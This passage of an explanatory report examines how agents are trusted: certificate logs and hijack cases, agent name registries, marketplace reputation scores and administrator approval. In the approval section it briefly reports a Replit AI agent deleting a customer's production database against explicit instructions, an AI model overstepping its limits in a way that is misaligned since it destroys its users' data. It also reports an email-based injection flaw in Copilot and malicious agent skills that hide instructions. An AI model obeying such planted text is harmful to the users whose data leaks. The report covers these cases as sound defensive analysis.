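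Monitors read the log entries. One monitoring company, SSLMate, keeps a 51-terabyte database with the contents of every log, and its Cert Spotter service uses it to alert domain owners. The database also helps with investigations. In *CAs are issuing broken certificates again*, on agwa.name, SSLMate's owner recounts how an outsider, Arabella Barks, posted about a faulty certificate on a Mozilla mailing list, which was followed by a search of the database for others like it. But a monitor can usually tell only that a certificate exists, and often only the domain's owner knows whether it is legitimate.

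Openness has a disadvantage for the owners too. Until 2026, some companies kept their certificates out of the logs to hide the names of internal systems or unreleased products. Certera's *Chrome Policy Update 2026* warned customers of DigiCert, one of the largest CAs, that this option would end on 1 June and that the names would then be permanently public.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Between 18 February 2024 and 26 August 2025, Fina, a Croatian CA, signed twelve certificates covering 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. That address belongs to Cloudflare's public DNS service, which millions of devices use to find websites. Someone who could impersonate the service could send those devices to addresses of their own choosing. Cloudflare noticed none of the twelve certificates, even though it runs some of the public logs and a monitor that alerts its customers to new certificates.

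Fina told Cloudflare that it had been testing its systems and had made an error when entering the addresses. The certificates fit this explanation. The one that Cloudflare reproduced named a fictional company, TEST D.D., and most of the domains on the twelve, such as test11.hr, didn't exist. Fina revoked five within 33 minutes, but the other seven stayed valid for 9 to 102 days. Fina had signed the certificates with its real keys, so any software that trusted Fina would have accepted them. Fina also said that it had destroyed the matching private keys, but Cloudflare couldn't verify this.

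The certificates were in the public logs all this time. Cloudflare gives three reasons for missing them. Its monitoring system failed to raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses rather than domain names. It had not built adequate filters for the alerts that customers and staff can receive, and it had too many names and certificates to review the alerts by hand. Because of the noise, it had also not switched on alerts for all its domains.

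On 1 September 2025, an outsider posted about a possible unauthorised certificate on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. Cloudflare received a report through its official channel for security problems the next morning and another early on 3 September, but staff misclassified both. The right team learned of the problem only at 10:59 UTC that day, from a message on a public mailing list about Certificate Transparency.

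Once the right people found out about the problem, after more than 18 months, they fixed it in less than 20 hours. Cloudflare alerted Fina, Microsoft and the European trust service provider within 80 minutes. Microsoft was blocking the certificates by the evening, and Fina revoked the last one at 06:33 the next morning.

The case largely supports the view that open evidence protects only if someone looks at it. But looking wasn't enough either, since two people reported the certificates without result. The security blog Unmitigated Risk (2025) asks whether Cloudflare had a proper process for acting on alerts, which seems the right question. It also makes the best case for keeping a log that nobody is reading, which is that some attackers, though nobody knows how many, may have stayed away because the logs would record what they did. The blog points out that attackers can also use the logs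 to find small, careless CAs that some software still trusts.

This deterrent works only if the victim's software requires logging. Most DNS programs don't check for SCTs, so an attacker who controlled Fina's signing key could have kept a forged certificate out of the logs without making it less effective against them. Fina's test certificates were in the logs only because Fina had submitted them, and Cloudflare calls the detection "a lucky one". Windows trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple devices didn't.

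Many agents connect through libraries that don't require logging either, as the eMudhra case showed. Adding the requirement to a program doesn't guarantee that the certificates it accepts were logged, because the program also needs a current list of logs. For apps that rely on old lists, Google has provided frozen ones that include two imitation logs whose signing keys are freely available. This keeps the apps working, but anyone can forge the SCTs they require.

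Shorter certificate lifetimes would have limited the damage even if nobody had been checking. Unmitigated Risk notes that Let's Encrypt's certificates for IP addresses last only about six days. Fina's lasted a year, and one was still valid 102 days after issue, when Fina revoked it because Cloudflare had complained.

### Checking a domain from several places

A CA can avoid signing a false certificate only if its own check is hard to fool. When the CA looks for its random string at the applicant's domain, an attacker can interfere with the request's route. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell one another which addresses they can reach. An attacker whose network falsely announces the domain's addresses can receive some of the traffic meant for them, including the CA's request. The attacker can then supply the string and get the certificate.

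The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC067v3* (2024) refers to attacks of this kind on two cryptocurrency services, KLAYswap and Celer Bridge. Such a diversion may affect only part of the internet, so the ballot proposed that CAs repeat the check from distant locations. All 22 CAs that voted supported it, as did the browser makers.

The forum has tightened the requirement in stages. Under the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, a CA has had to use its main location and at least four remote ones since 15 June 2026, and it will need five remote ones from 15 December. The locations must be at least 500 kilometres apart, and those that confirm the result must lie in at least two of the world's five regions for managing internet addresses. If a CA uses five or fewer remote locations, only one may fail to confirm the result. A CA can retry a failed check immediately and as often as it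 likes, but it can't combine confirmations from different attempts.

Suppose a diversion has a 30% chance of capturing the traffic from any one location, independently of the others. An attacker then has a 30% chance of fooling a CA that checks from a single location. If the CA requires confirmation from its main location and at least three of four remote ones, the chance falls to 0.3 × (4 × 0.3³ × 0.7 + 0.3⁴), or about 2.5%. If it requires at least four of five remote ones, the chance is about 0.9%. Real routes overlap, so the true gain is probably smaller. The calculation also assumes that the attacker interferes with the routes to the right server. If the attacker can change which server is the right one, every location will get the false answer.

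### Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa

Each country-code ending, such as .gh for Ghana, has a registry, an organisation that keeps the master record of which DNS servers are responsible for each domain. Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 attackers compromised the country-code domains of Ghana, Sierra Leone (.sl) and American Samoa (.as), altered authoritative DNS records, and obtained certificates for several Google domains and for other organisations' domains. Nobody had broken into Google's own systems, and Google saw no reason to believe that the CAs had done anything wrong. The CAs had queried the proper source, but the attackers controlled it, so checking from more locations would have made no difference.

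In *Attackers Hijack .gh, .sl, and .as Registries to Obtain Certificates* (2026), The Hacker News lists twelve certificates for Google and YouTube names that it found by searching the logs. The last column below is calculated from that list.

| Domain ending | Certificates and issuer | First in the logs | Revoked | Hours between, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .gh | 2, Let's Encrypt | 22 September | 26 September | 87 |
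| .sl | 1, ZeroSSL | 25 September | 26 September | 34 |
| .sl | 5, Let's Encrypt | 25 September | 1 October | 158 |
| .as | 4, Let's Encrypt | 27 September | 1 October | 111 |

Google wrote on 6 October that it had learned of the hijacks the week before. It blocked the hijackers' certificates for its own sites in Chrome and asked the CAs to revoke them. Then it used the logs to look for other victims. *Attackers Hijack Three ccTLDs to Obtain Google Certificates* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that these included leading global brands. Google also blocked the hijackers' certificates for these victims' sites and contacted the owners where it could.

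Because the logs are public, journalists could count the unauthorized certificates themselves. The news site iTnews compared the logs with Chrome's blocklist and found 32, a total that CircleID repeats in *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates*. Nobody has independently reproduced that figure. In each country, the attackers got most of their certificates within about 90 minutes.

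The dates in the table suggest that the watchers could have done better. All the other recent certificates for google.com.gh, google.sl and google.as came from Google's own CA, so an alert for any other issuer could have caught the false ones soon after they entered the logs. Somebody had evidently noticed the Ghanaian certificates by 26 September, when Let's Encrypt revoked them. But the attackers obtained certificates for American Samoa's domains the next day, and Let's Encrypt didn't revoke the ones for Sierra Leone until 1 October. Apparently nobody had yet connected the three incidents.

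APNIC's *DNS-OARC 30* (2019) called the logs "completely ineffective" at catching name hijacks in real time. Judging by these dates, that still seems about right for the first few days, although the logs proved very useful for finding the victims afterwards.

In *A Deep Dive on the Recent Widespread DNS Hijacking* (2019), a mailing-list discussion, Bill Woodcock complained that two CAs, Comodo and Let's Encrypt, had issued certificates to DNS hijackers. He suspected that the attackers had used Comodo against his organisation because Let's Encrypt checked DNSSEC, a system in which domain owners sign their DNS records. If any CA can sign for any name, attackers can choose one that skips a check.

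All certificate authorities must now check DNSSEC signatures from their main location, and this appears to have stopped one attack. On 17 April 2026, attackers redirected the domain of eth.limo, a cryptocurrency service, to their own DNS servers. They didn't have the key that signs eth.limo's records, so software that checked the signatures rejected their answers. *Work at the CA/Browser Forum (DNSSEC Ballot SC-085v2) Directly Mitigating an Attack* (Birge-Lee, 2026) reports that the attackers obtained no certificates. Birge-Lee drafted the original version of the rule and so has an interest in its success, but the mechanism is sound. The check gives less protection if attackers control a registry, because the registry publishes the fingerprint of each domain's signing key and the attackers could replace that fingerprint.

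An attacker who hijacked a domain may still be able to get certificates for it after the owner regains control, because the rules let a CA rely on a completed domain check for up to 200 days. That limit falls to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and to 10 days in 2029. Under the rules alone, someone who passed a check on 22 September 2026 could request another certificate from the same CA until mid-March 2027. Google recommends restoring a strict CAA record, the DNS entry that names which CAs may issue certificates for a domain, and tying it to the owner's account with the CA. CAs must check the record again before they issue a new certificate, but they don't have to honour the account restriction until 15 March 2027. The record doesn't help during a hijack, because the attackers can rewrite it.

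Google also warned domain owners not to rely on Chrome's blocking. Its search may have missed some domains, and the blocks don't reliably protect people who use other software.

### Agent Name Service: a log for agents

The Agent Name Service (ANS) applies this combination of domain names, certificates and logs to agents. In Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, an agent's name contains its version number and its domain. The supplier's agent might be called ans://v1.0.0.orders.example.com. To register it, the supplier would go through these steps with a buyer at the end:

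1. The supplier shows a registration authority that it controls orders.example.com and has a certificate for the agent.
2. The registration authority records the registration in a transparency log, which returns a receipt.
3. When the purchasing agent makes contact, it checks that the agent's identity belongs to the domain, that the registration is current, and that the other side holds the private key. It can verify the receipt without contacting the log.

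The purchasing agent can then identify the domain responsible for the agent it has reached. The application, not ANS, determines what that agent may do.

The published specifications are still drafts. A technical steering committee guides the project, which belongs to LF Projects, a legal entity of the Linux Foundation. Software kits are available in Go, Rust and Java. Developers can run the registration authority and the log on their own machines, but the project's overview does not name an operator of a public log.

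If the supplier ran its own log and nobody else had kept the earlier roots, it could delete an awkward registration, rebuild the tree and sign a new root. On the web, several organisations run logs, Google tests them, and companies such as SSLMate copy every entry. ANS would need people paid to do the same work for agents.

ANS also inherits the weakness that the September attackers used. If someone hijacked the supplier's domain and registered an agent under its name, the log would record the registration and the purchasing agent would see a valid receipt. Only the supplier could be sure that something was wrong, and a small supplier is unlikely to monitor its log entries more closely than Cloudflare did.

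The purchasing agent could, however, use the date in the log. The CAs revoked all twelve of the Google and YouTube certificates within seven days of their first log entries. An agent that refused any certificate first logged less than a week earlier, and checked the rest for revocation, would have rejected all twelve. But honest suppliers would have to obtain each certificate a week before using it. After an emergency such as eMudhra's, customers who had to replace their certificates at short notice would have been unable to sell to such an agent for a week.

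## Platform scores: reputation computed by one operator

A certificate identifies the company the purchasing agent has reached, but it doesn't show whether the supplier's last ten customers got their sensors. A marketplace that handled those sales could have a record of this. Online marketplaces have long turned such records into public scores, and markets for AI agents are starting to do the same. In June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange OKX announced a marketplace where agents hire each other and settle payments themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026).

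### From transactions to a number

A marketplace operator sees each transaction, collects ratings, discards those it suspects of being fake or unfair, and weights the rest. It publishes the result as a score, which it often uses to rank sellers in search results or to suspend them.

Upwork, a marketplace for human freelancers, documents these steps in unusual detail. It asks clients for feedback, but ignores feedback from clients it has suspended or flagged as hard to work with. Jobs with higher earnings count for more, and long-term clients can improve the score. Upwork's *How is my Job Success Score calculated* gives the formula "at a high level" as successful outcomes minus negative ones, divided by all outcomes. A freelancer with 19 successful contracts and one negative one would therefore score (19 − 1)/20, or 90%, instead of 100%. Upwork calls 90% excellent and warns that freelancers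 below 79% may struggle to find new clients.

Upwork calculates the score over 6, 12 and 24 months and shows the best of the three. Suppose a freelancer has completed 40 contracts in two years, eight of them in the last six months, and that four of those eight went badly but none of the earlier ones did. Without weights, the six-month score is zero and the two-year score is 80%, so the profile shows 80%. This helps freelancers who have had a bad spell, but it can hide a recent decline from buyers.

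The published scores of agent marketplaces tend to be vaguer. Agentverse's *Ranking* lists the factors that affect search rank on Agentverse, a marketplace run by Fetch.ai. Agents rise if they have many recent interactions, complete their tasks, get positive feedback and work successfully with ASI:One, the operator's own AI service. They also gain from a verified identity, a clear description file and a recognisable avatar, and even a strong agent can lose visibility without the last two. Agentverse adds up points for these factors but does not publish how many each is worth, so a buyer can't tell how much of a high rank comes from completed tasks rather than a well-presented profile. In 2025, Fetch.ai's *Introducing agent rank improving agent search through network centrality* described another factor, AgentRank, based on an agent's position in the network. AgentRank isn't on the current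 list, so developers can't tell whether it still counts.

Every app on AgentExchange, the marketplace run by the software company Salesforce, has a "trust score". Salesforce's *How Does AgentExchange Search Work?* explains that this score combines customer feedback with signs that the publisher maintains the app, such as recent updates. The score is the third most important factor in search results, after matching keywords and matching meaning. Salesforce gives no formula or weights, and warns publishers that rankings and trust scores may change.

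### What a single operator does well

An operator that processes payments can limit ratings to people who bought something. This makes fake ratings more expensive, because each one requires a sale. If the marketplace takes a 10% commission, a supplier that buys from itself for 1,000 dollars to earn a good rating loses 100 dollars. Weighting ratings by the value of the job, as Upwork does, prevents fifty sham one-dollar sales from outweighing a single large order that went wrong.

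The operator can also make a name hard to replace. Gatta and colleagues mention verified payment methods, business credentials and legal identity checks as ways platforms do this. A banned supplier then needs a new bank account or a new company before it can return. The operator can suspend a supplier quickly and without going to court, although this raises the question of appeals, discussed later. Nullpath, a small marketplace for agents, may suspend an agent whose score falls below 20 out of 100, and most agents there wait 24 hours after a job to be paid.

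A good design can also remove one reason to lie, the fear of retaliation. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studies a freelance marketplace that gives both sides 14 days to leave feedback and reveals the two ratings together, so neither side can answer a bad rating with another. On this marketplace, 82% of employers leave feedback.

### Why the stars drift upwards

Even in that marketplace, ratings became much less informative. Filippas and colleagues found that the average score employers gave workers rose from 3.74 stars out of five at the beginning of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. The share of contracts with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%. Some of the increase could reflect better work, so they looked for other measures of what employers thought.

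For ten months, the platform collected private ratings that it didn't show to workers or other employers. These ratings fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% had publicly given at least four stars. Filippas and colleagues also trained a statistical model on early reviews to predict a review's star rating from its wording. Applying it to later reviews, they found that more than half of the increase in ratings over six years was inflation. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015.

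The likely cause is that employers don't want to harm the worker or deal with the worker's complaints. Once most workers have five stars, a four-star rating does more damage, so employers become reluctant to give even that. The platform accidentally tested this explanation when it began publishing the private ratings as averages over batches of employers. Workers generally couldn't tell who had given which rating, so employers should have had little fear of retaliation. But the private ratings began to rise immediately, while the tone of the written reviews changed little. This is good evidence that employers were sparing the workers rather than protecting themselves.

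Platforms have found rating inflation hard to fix. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) describes how eBay made buyers' detailed ratings anonymous in 2007 and later stopped sellers from rating buyers negatively, yet inflation largely persisted across online platforms. Agents that rate other agents may not inflate scores out of sympathy, though nobody has shown that they would be stricter. The purchasing agent should therefore compare a score with the platform's average. On the marketplace that Filippas and colleagues studied, a supplier with 4.7 stars would have been below average in 2016.

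### Fakes, hidden formulas and the operator's interests

Tying ratings to sales doesn't stop determined sellers from faking them. *Reputation dependent pricing strategy* (2021), an analysis of a Chinese marketplace, describes sellers who use bots or sham buyers to leave positive ratings on fake transactions. An operator can look for buyers that share a payment card or always praise the same seller. Counting different buyers also helps a little. Google Cloud's *Virtuals Protocol* reports that the Virtuals Protocol agent marketplace lets users search by number of unique buyers, success rates and reviews. But a seller that can create buyer accounts cheaply can also inflate the buyer count.

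Usage is even easier to fake when it is free. Agentverse's *Setup Guide* advises developers to get at least ten interactions by triggering their own agent "with real or test prompts so usage signals can build". Those interactions are not evidence that any customer was satisfied, though they may be a sensible way to check that the agent works.

Operators can argue that their formulas should stay secret because cheats could use a published one to work out what to fake. But secrecy also prevents suppliers from checking whether their scores are correct, and buyers from checking whether the scores measure anything they care about. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Explorer*, which scores agents in the blockchain registry described at the start, publishes its formula. Half of the score comes from feedback and 20% from a measure of resistance to Sybil attacks. Anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation,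 and Quicknode treats any difference in the result as a bug in its own software. This protects against a dishonest calculation but not against dishonest ratings. A published formula can also still need fixing. In version 1.2, for example, Quicknode stopped counting ratings outside the range from 0 to 100, which it had previously changed to the nearest limit.

A hidden formula is especially worrying when the operator earns money from what the formula rewards. Agentverse gives more visibility to agents registered on the main network of its own ecosystem. According to Agentverse's *Agents Ranking*, an older guide, developers who ran such an agent on their own computers had to pay for registration in FET, that network's cryptocurrency. Registration may well reflect a developer's commitment, but it also brings business to the network, and outsiders can't separate the two without knowing the formula's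 weights. Any operator that depends on commissions loses revenue when it suspends a busy seller. It also has little reason to correct inflated ratings that make its whole market look good.

### Records that stay behind, and records that last too long

A supplier with 500 good ratings on one platform usually starts with none on another. *Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) points out that data on how agents are used is "fragmented and private", which prevents a ranking across platforms. *SwarmScore* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, proposes a signed score that an agent could take from one marketplace to another. The score would be calculated from transactions using a public formula. Buyers could check the signature without contacting the issuer, but they would still have to trust the issuer's account of the transactions.

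When each platform keeps its own reputation records, honest suppliers lose their reputation if they leave, which gives the operator power over them. Separate records also make bans less effective, because a dishonest supplier banned from one marketplace can open on another where nobody knows about the ban. Portable scores would help honest suppliers more than they would catch cheats, since a cheat can decline to show a bad score. To catch cheats, platforms would have to share their bans and agree on how to recognise accounts with the same owner.

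An agent can also keep a high score after its work gets worse. Mittal (2026) warns in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* that a provider can replace the model behind an agent without changing its listing. Suppose the supplier agent has 500 ratings with an average of 4.9 stars, and its owner switches to a cheaper model whose work deserves 3 stars. After 50 more customers rate it honestly, its lifetime average is still 4.7, and rating inflation would make it higher.

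Mittal argues that this also harms careful providers. A buyer who can't tell good agents from bad ones will pay only for average quality, so a provider gets no return on spending for a better model. Neither MCP nor A2A gives agents a standard place to state how reliable they are or when that claim should expire. Mittal proposes that a new version should invalidate the old evidence and trigger new tests. Mittal argues by analogy with other markets rather than from an experiment, but the problem is plausible, and a platform often cannot see which model a supplier is running.

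Under the proposal, honest suppliers would lose part of their record each time they improved their agent, so some would put off updates or conceal them. Salesforce's trust score instead encourages updates by rewarding recent ones, but Salesforce doesn't explain whether ratings from before an update still count in full. A reasonable compromise would be to show the old and new ratings separately, with the number of customers behind each.

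### The cost of disposable names

A ban or a bad score deters a supplier only if the supplier can't return under a new name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (1999) analyzed how cooperation changes when new names are free. In their model, players meet in random pairs each round, and everyone can look up what each name has done before. If both players cooperate, each earns 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the other player loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything.

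When names are permanent, everyone can cooperate, because the next partner will punish a player who has cheated. If players can change names freely, one can cheat to take 2 points, adopt a new name and meet another trusting partner. In Friedman and Resnick's solution, newcomers have to accept bad treatment from established players. A cheat then gains 1 extra point today, but after changing its name it loses 1 point in the next round instead of earning 1. That 2-point difference outweighs the gain, so the player is better off keeping its name and its reputation.

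Distrusting newcomers also penalizes the honest ones, which wastes chances to cooperate. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement can produce significantly more cooperation than this one. In theory, everyone could trust newcomers and stop cooperating forever after the first case of cheating, but then a single mistake would end cooperation across the whole market.

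Agent marketplaces differ in how they treat newcomers. In AbbaBaba's *Agent Trust Score*, new agents start at zero and can take only small jobs, with limits that rise as their reputation grows, which is a form of dues. EvoMap's *Reputation System*, which scores agents on the work they publish, starts newcomers at 50 out of 100 and counts their negative marks at half weight until they have published more than five items. Penalties also fade by 3% a day, so about 40% of a penalty remains after a month. This is friendlier to honest newcomers, but an agent whose score has dropped well below 50 may do better to start again under a new identity, unless something else deters it.

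Friedman and Resnick discuss two alternatives to dues. An entry fee makes new names costly, but it keeps out honest people who expect to earn little. A provider could instead issue each person only one name per market, not visibly linked to their real identity. That would preserve anonymity and make bans permanent, but it requires an authority that can recognise a person who comes back for a second name. For AI agents, the authority would have to recognise their owners.

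### When a good reputation is worth cashing in

Gatta and colleagues turn the problem into a calculation of profit. In their model, demand is the amount of business that customers entrust to a supplier. It depends on the level of the supplier's ratings and the maturity of the evidence behind them. Both range from 0 to 1, and recent evidence counts most. In the simulations, demand equals the square root of the product of level and maturity. A supplier with a level of 0.9 and a maturity of 0.81 has a demand of 0.85, but with the same level and a maturity of 0.04, its demand is 0.19.

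In each period the supplier can do the work and earn a fee, or take its customers' money. If it cheats and starts again under a new name, it pays a reset cost and has to rebuild its demand from almost nothing.

Suppose, in a simplified version, that the supplier makes an honest profit of 10 a month, measured in hundreds of dollars, and that its reputation stays the same. A discount factor of 0.95 means that a payment next month is worth 95% of the same payment today. The honest business is therefore worth 10/(1 − 0.95) = 200. If the supplier cheats, it keeps a one-time gain G, pays 5 for a new identity and starts a smaller business worth 120 today. Cheating pays if

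G + 120 − 5 > 200, which means G > 85.

The manufacturer's order of 5,000 dollars is 50 on this scale, too little to make cheating worthwhile, but two such orders at the same time would be enough. If the platform's identity checks reduced the value of restarting from 120 to 20, the gain from cheating would have to exceed 185. If a new identity could rebuild its business quickly enough to make restarting worth 180, a gain of 25 would suffice, so a single order would make cheating worthwhile.

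A better reputation gives a supplier more future business to lose but also more money to steal, so it doesn't always make the supplier safer. Gatta and colleagues assume in their baseline simulations that a supplier earns 6 cents per period on each dollar of business and could steal 70 cents of it. With a discount factor of 0.95, the honest income from an extra dollar of business is worth 1.20 dollars, so a growing reputation strengthens the incentive to be honest. With a factor of 0.9, that income is worth only 60 cents, so the temptation to steal grows with reputation. This result applies when reputations change slowly. The discount factor is lower when customers come less often, so a supplier of rarely needed parts deserves more caution than its rating alone would warrant.

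Nullpath pays agents immediately, instead of after 24 hours, if they have a score of at least 60 and ten completed jobs. An agent could complete ten small jobs to avoid the delay, then take a large order and disappear with the money.

The simulations support suspending suppliers that cheat. Cheating is generally profitable in fewer situations if the supplier has to start again than if it can keep its old name with a lower score, because keeping the name also preserves the maturity of its record.

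### What a deposit adds and costs

A supplier that has posted a stake loses money as well as reputation when it cheats. Suppose the platform requires a deposit of 30 from the supplier and a proportionate deposit from any new identity. The deposit ties up money the supplier could have used elsewhere, and the table shows how much this matters in the simplified example.

| | No deposit | Deposit costs 1% a month | Deposit costs 8% a month |
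|---|---|---|---|
| Value of staying honest | 200 | 194 | 152 |
| Value of restarting, minus reset cost and lost deposit | 115 | 81.4 | 56.2 |
| Gain above which cheating pays | 85 | 112.6 | 95.8 |

At 1% a month, the deposit of 30 raises the threshold by 27.6, but at 8% it adds only 10.8 because honest work is less profitable. Gatta and colleagues show that when tying up money is expensive enough, a larger deposit can even increase the temptation to cheat for a supplier with a lot of business. In the limiting case they solve exactly, where reputations don't change with each job, a deposit never turns an honest supplier into a cheat as long as it costs less than the fees it allows the supplier to earn. They leave larger deposits for future research.

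Deposits can also reduce the quality of honest work. A supplier invests in quality to attract more business later, and a deposit that grows with its business makes that extra business less profitable. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest deposit that still prevents cheating. Paying interest on the deposit would also help. In their model, a supplier also makes less effort as its rating rises, because it has less to gain from improving the rating further, and more effort as its record matures.

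The model assumes that ratings follow quality and that cheating damages the supplier's reputation. It hasn't been tested against data from agent markets. The rating inflation that Filippas and colleagues measured weakens the first assumption. If buyers give five stars to mediocre work, the supplier gains little by doing better.

The purchasing agent can rely less on all these estimates if the supplier has less to gain from cheating. If the platform holds the 5,000 dollars until the sensors arrive, the supplier can't take the money and vanish, whatever its reputation. ERC-8183, a blockchain standard proposed in February 2026, works similarly. The client deposits the payment, the provider submits its work, and an evaluator decides whether to pay the provider or refund the client. The client then has to trust the evaluator, which may have a score of its own.

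## Administrator approval: one person or office admits the agent

Before the purchasing agent can contact any supplier, someone at the manufacturer has to give it access to the company's systems. That person can't wait for the agent to build up a score before judging whether it should have the access it requests.

Approval takes three forms. An organisation's administrator registers an agent and grants it permissions, such as access to the order database, and this decision may cover months of the agent's work. A store or directory reviews software before listing it, and its decision affects every customer who installs the software. A user answers a prompt about a single action, such as paying an invoice.

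### How a company registers an agent

Companies use Microsoft Entra to manage accounts and access, and its Agent ID service gives AI agents their own accounts. Each account comes from a blueprint, a template with the credentials and shared permissions for agents of the same type. A software company can also publish a blueprint in Microsoft's catalogs for its customers to use.

If the manufacturer gets its purchasing agent this way, the blueprint names its publisher and lists the data and functions the agent needs. According to Microsoft's guide to blueprints, the administrator sees this list when deciding whether to approve the agent. The list itself grants no permissions. The administrator can then give them to a single agent or to the blueprint, which can pass them on automatically to every agent created from it.

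After approval, the administrator can look up each agent's description, status, permissions and sign-ins, according to Microsoft's guide to managing agents. The same page lists the agent's owners, who handle its technical operation, and its sponsors, who are accountable for its purpose and for decisions about its access. If a sponsor leaves the company, the role passes to the sponsor's manager. The company can also grant access in packages that expire, and a sponsor who wants an extension needs a new approval.

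Entra logs agents' sign-ins and administrative changes, and checks for six kinds of suspicious behaviour, including bursts of sign-ins. When an administrator confirms that an agent is compromised, its risk level rises to "high", but this blocks the agent only if the company has already set up a policy to block high-risk agents. According to Microsoft's FAQ, the audit logs mix agents' actions with those of ordinary applications and users, so an investigator may have to look up an identifier to find out whether it belongs to an agent.

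The administrator can disable one agent, a blueprint with all its agents, or every agent identity in the company. A disabled agent can't sign in or get new access tokens, the temporary passes that other systems accept. The independent change log *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* records that sponsors can disable an agent too, but only an owner or administrator can re-enable it. That seems sensible, since wrongly stopping an agent usually does less harm than wrongly restarting one.

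Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* warns that a company-wide ban could push teams to build agents under generic application accounts, which are harder to tell apart from other software. An administrator who imposes the ban may therefore know less about which agents are running. A policy that blocks agent identities also doesn't apply to an agent working on behalf of a signed-in employee.

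### Why approval suits a single organisation

The manufacturer's administrator knows what the purchasing agent is for. The agent needs the parts catalogue and the order database but not the payroll, and the administrator can refuse it payroll access however reputable its publisher is. If the agent misbehaves, the administrator can stop it within the company's systems without asking anyone else. A sponsor named in the records has to explain why the agent had its access, and the company can discipline that person. The company also bears much of the loss from a bad decision, so it has a stronger reason to be careful than a certifier that earns a fee either way.

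Permissions limit what an agent can reach, but they don't ensure that it uses its access well. In July 2025, an AI agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's entire production database despite explicit instructions not to (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026, *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*). Withholding permission to delete is a much stronger safeguard than instructing an agent not to delete anything.

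Administrators also have limited time. If a company has 3,000 agents and an administrator spends ten minutes on each, one round of reviews takes 500 hours. Four rounds a year would be more than a full-time job. Microsoft tells customers to expect thousands of agents, perhaps millions, and says that manual oversight "isn't possible" at that scale. In August 2026 it planned to clear requests for agents that had been pending since before 1 June, unless administrators dealt with them first (*Microsoft 365: One-time cleanup of aged pending requests in All Agents*). Some administrators had evidently left requests unanswered for more than two months.

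Part of this work can be automated. Entra has a preview policy that warns owners after an agent has been inactive for 60 days, disables it after 90 and deletes it after 455. This removes forgotten agents but doesn't address active ones that have more access than they need. For those, Microsoft is testing policies that require people to reconfirm an agent periodically, though a sponsor with fifty agents may confirm them as mechanically as an administrator approves them.

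### Prompts for single actions

A user who answers a prompt can see what the agent is trying to do at that moment, which an administrator could not have known months earlier. But a prompt is useful only if the user reads it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, name "consent fatigue" as a weakness of such prompts, where people asked to approve too many requests stop examining them. They did not measure how often users approve.

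An approval rate would not show how well users catch harmful requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which five are harmful. A user who approves everything has an approval rate of 100%, and a user who refuses only the harmful ones has a rate of 99.5%. A useful study would have to plant harmful requests among ordinary ones and count how many of the planted requests users refuse.

The example also shows how fatigue can develop. At 20 prompts a day, the user meets a harmful request about once every ten days and gets little practice in spotting one. Asking for approval only when an action is costly or hard to reverse would probably help more than asking every time. If the manufacturer lets its agent compare prices freely and requires approval only for orders above 200 dollars, the buyer gets fewer prompts and has more reason to read each one.

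Some harm happens without an approval prompt. Laws and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant through which a malicious email could extract sensitive data without any action by the user.

### A scan of 42,447 skills

Users often approve more than one action at a time, especially when they install a skill. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with small programs, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Liu and colleagues explain that an approved skill can read and write files, download code and open network connections without further approval. In December 2025, researchers at Cato CTRL demonstrated the danger with a skill that seemed to make animated images but could install ransomware.

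To find out how common such problems are, Liu and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from two directories in December 2025. They removed duplicates, very short skills, skills in other languages and those whose source had disappeared, which left 31,132. Two automatic scanners picked out 12,847 of these, and a language model judged each one in context. Of the 31,132 skills, 8,126 (26.1%) had at least one vulnerability.

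That figure needs care because Liu and colleagues define "vulnerability" broadly, to cover deliberately harmful code, careless code, and patterns that could enable even unintended harm. Some of the flagged skills are legitimate tools for security testing, and without that category the share falls to 24.8%. The more worrying figure is the 5.2% of skills, about 1,600, with a high-severity pattern, such as collecting passwords or hiding instructions from the user. Liu and colleagues consider these patterns strong signs of malicious intent, but they did not establish the developers' intent.

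Someone who installed ten of these skills at random would have about a 41% chance (1 − 0.948^10) of getting at least one with a high-severity pattern. Real users don't choose at random, and popular skills may be safer or more dangerous than average.

Neither directory required a security review before listing a skill, so the scan shows what a reviewer would have to deal with but not how much a reviewer would miss. The results are a good argument for review, but users can't infer from them how far to trust a directory that reviews its skills.

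Liu and colleagues' own checks give some idea of how well a review could work. Two security researchers examined 200 skills by hand and found 63 with vulnerabilities. The automatic process flagged 60 of the 200, correctly in 52 cases. It missed 11 vulnerable skills, so about 8% of those it passed had a problem. Reviewing each skill by hand took 15 to 30 minutes, and the researchers initially disagreed on 34 of the 200. At that speed, a single reviewer would need roughly 7,800 to 15,600 hours for all 31,132 skills, or about five to ten years of full-time work. A directory of this size almost has to rely on automatic scans, with people examining the doubtful cases.

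### Changes after approval

An approval applies to what the approver examined, and software can change afterwards. Liu and colleagues examined the weaknesses of a sample of 1,218 skills. Of these, 156 relied on other software without fixing which version to use, and 67 downloaded and ran code from elsewhere while running. A reviewer who approves such a skill may not have seen the code it will later run. The sample deliberately included a larger share of rare problems than the whole collection, so these counts don't measure how common the problems are.

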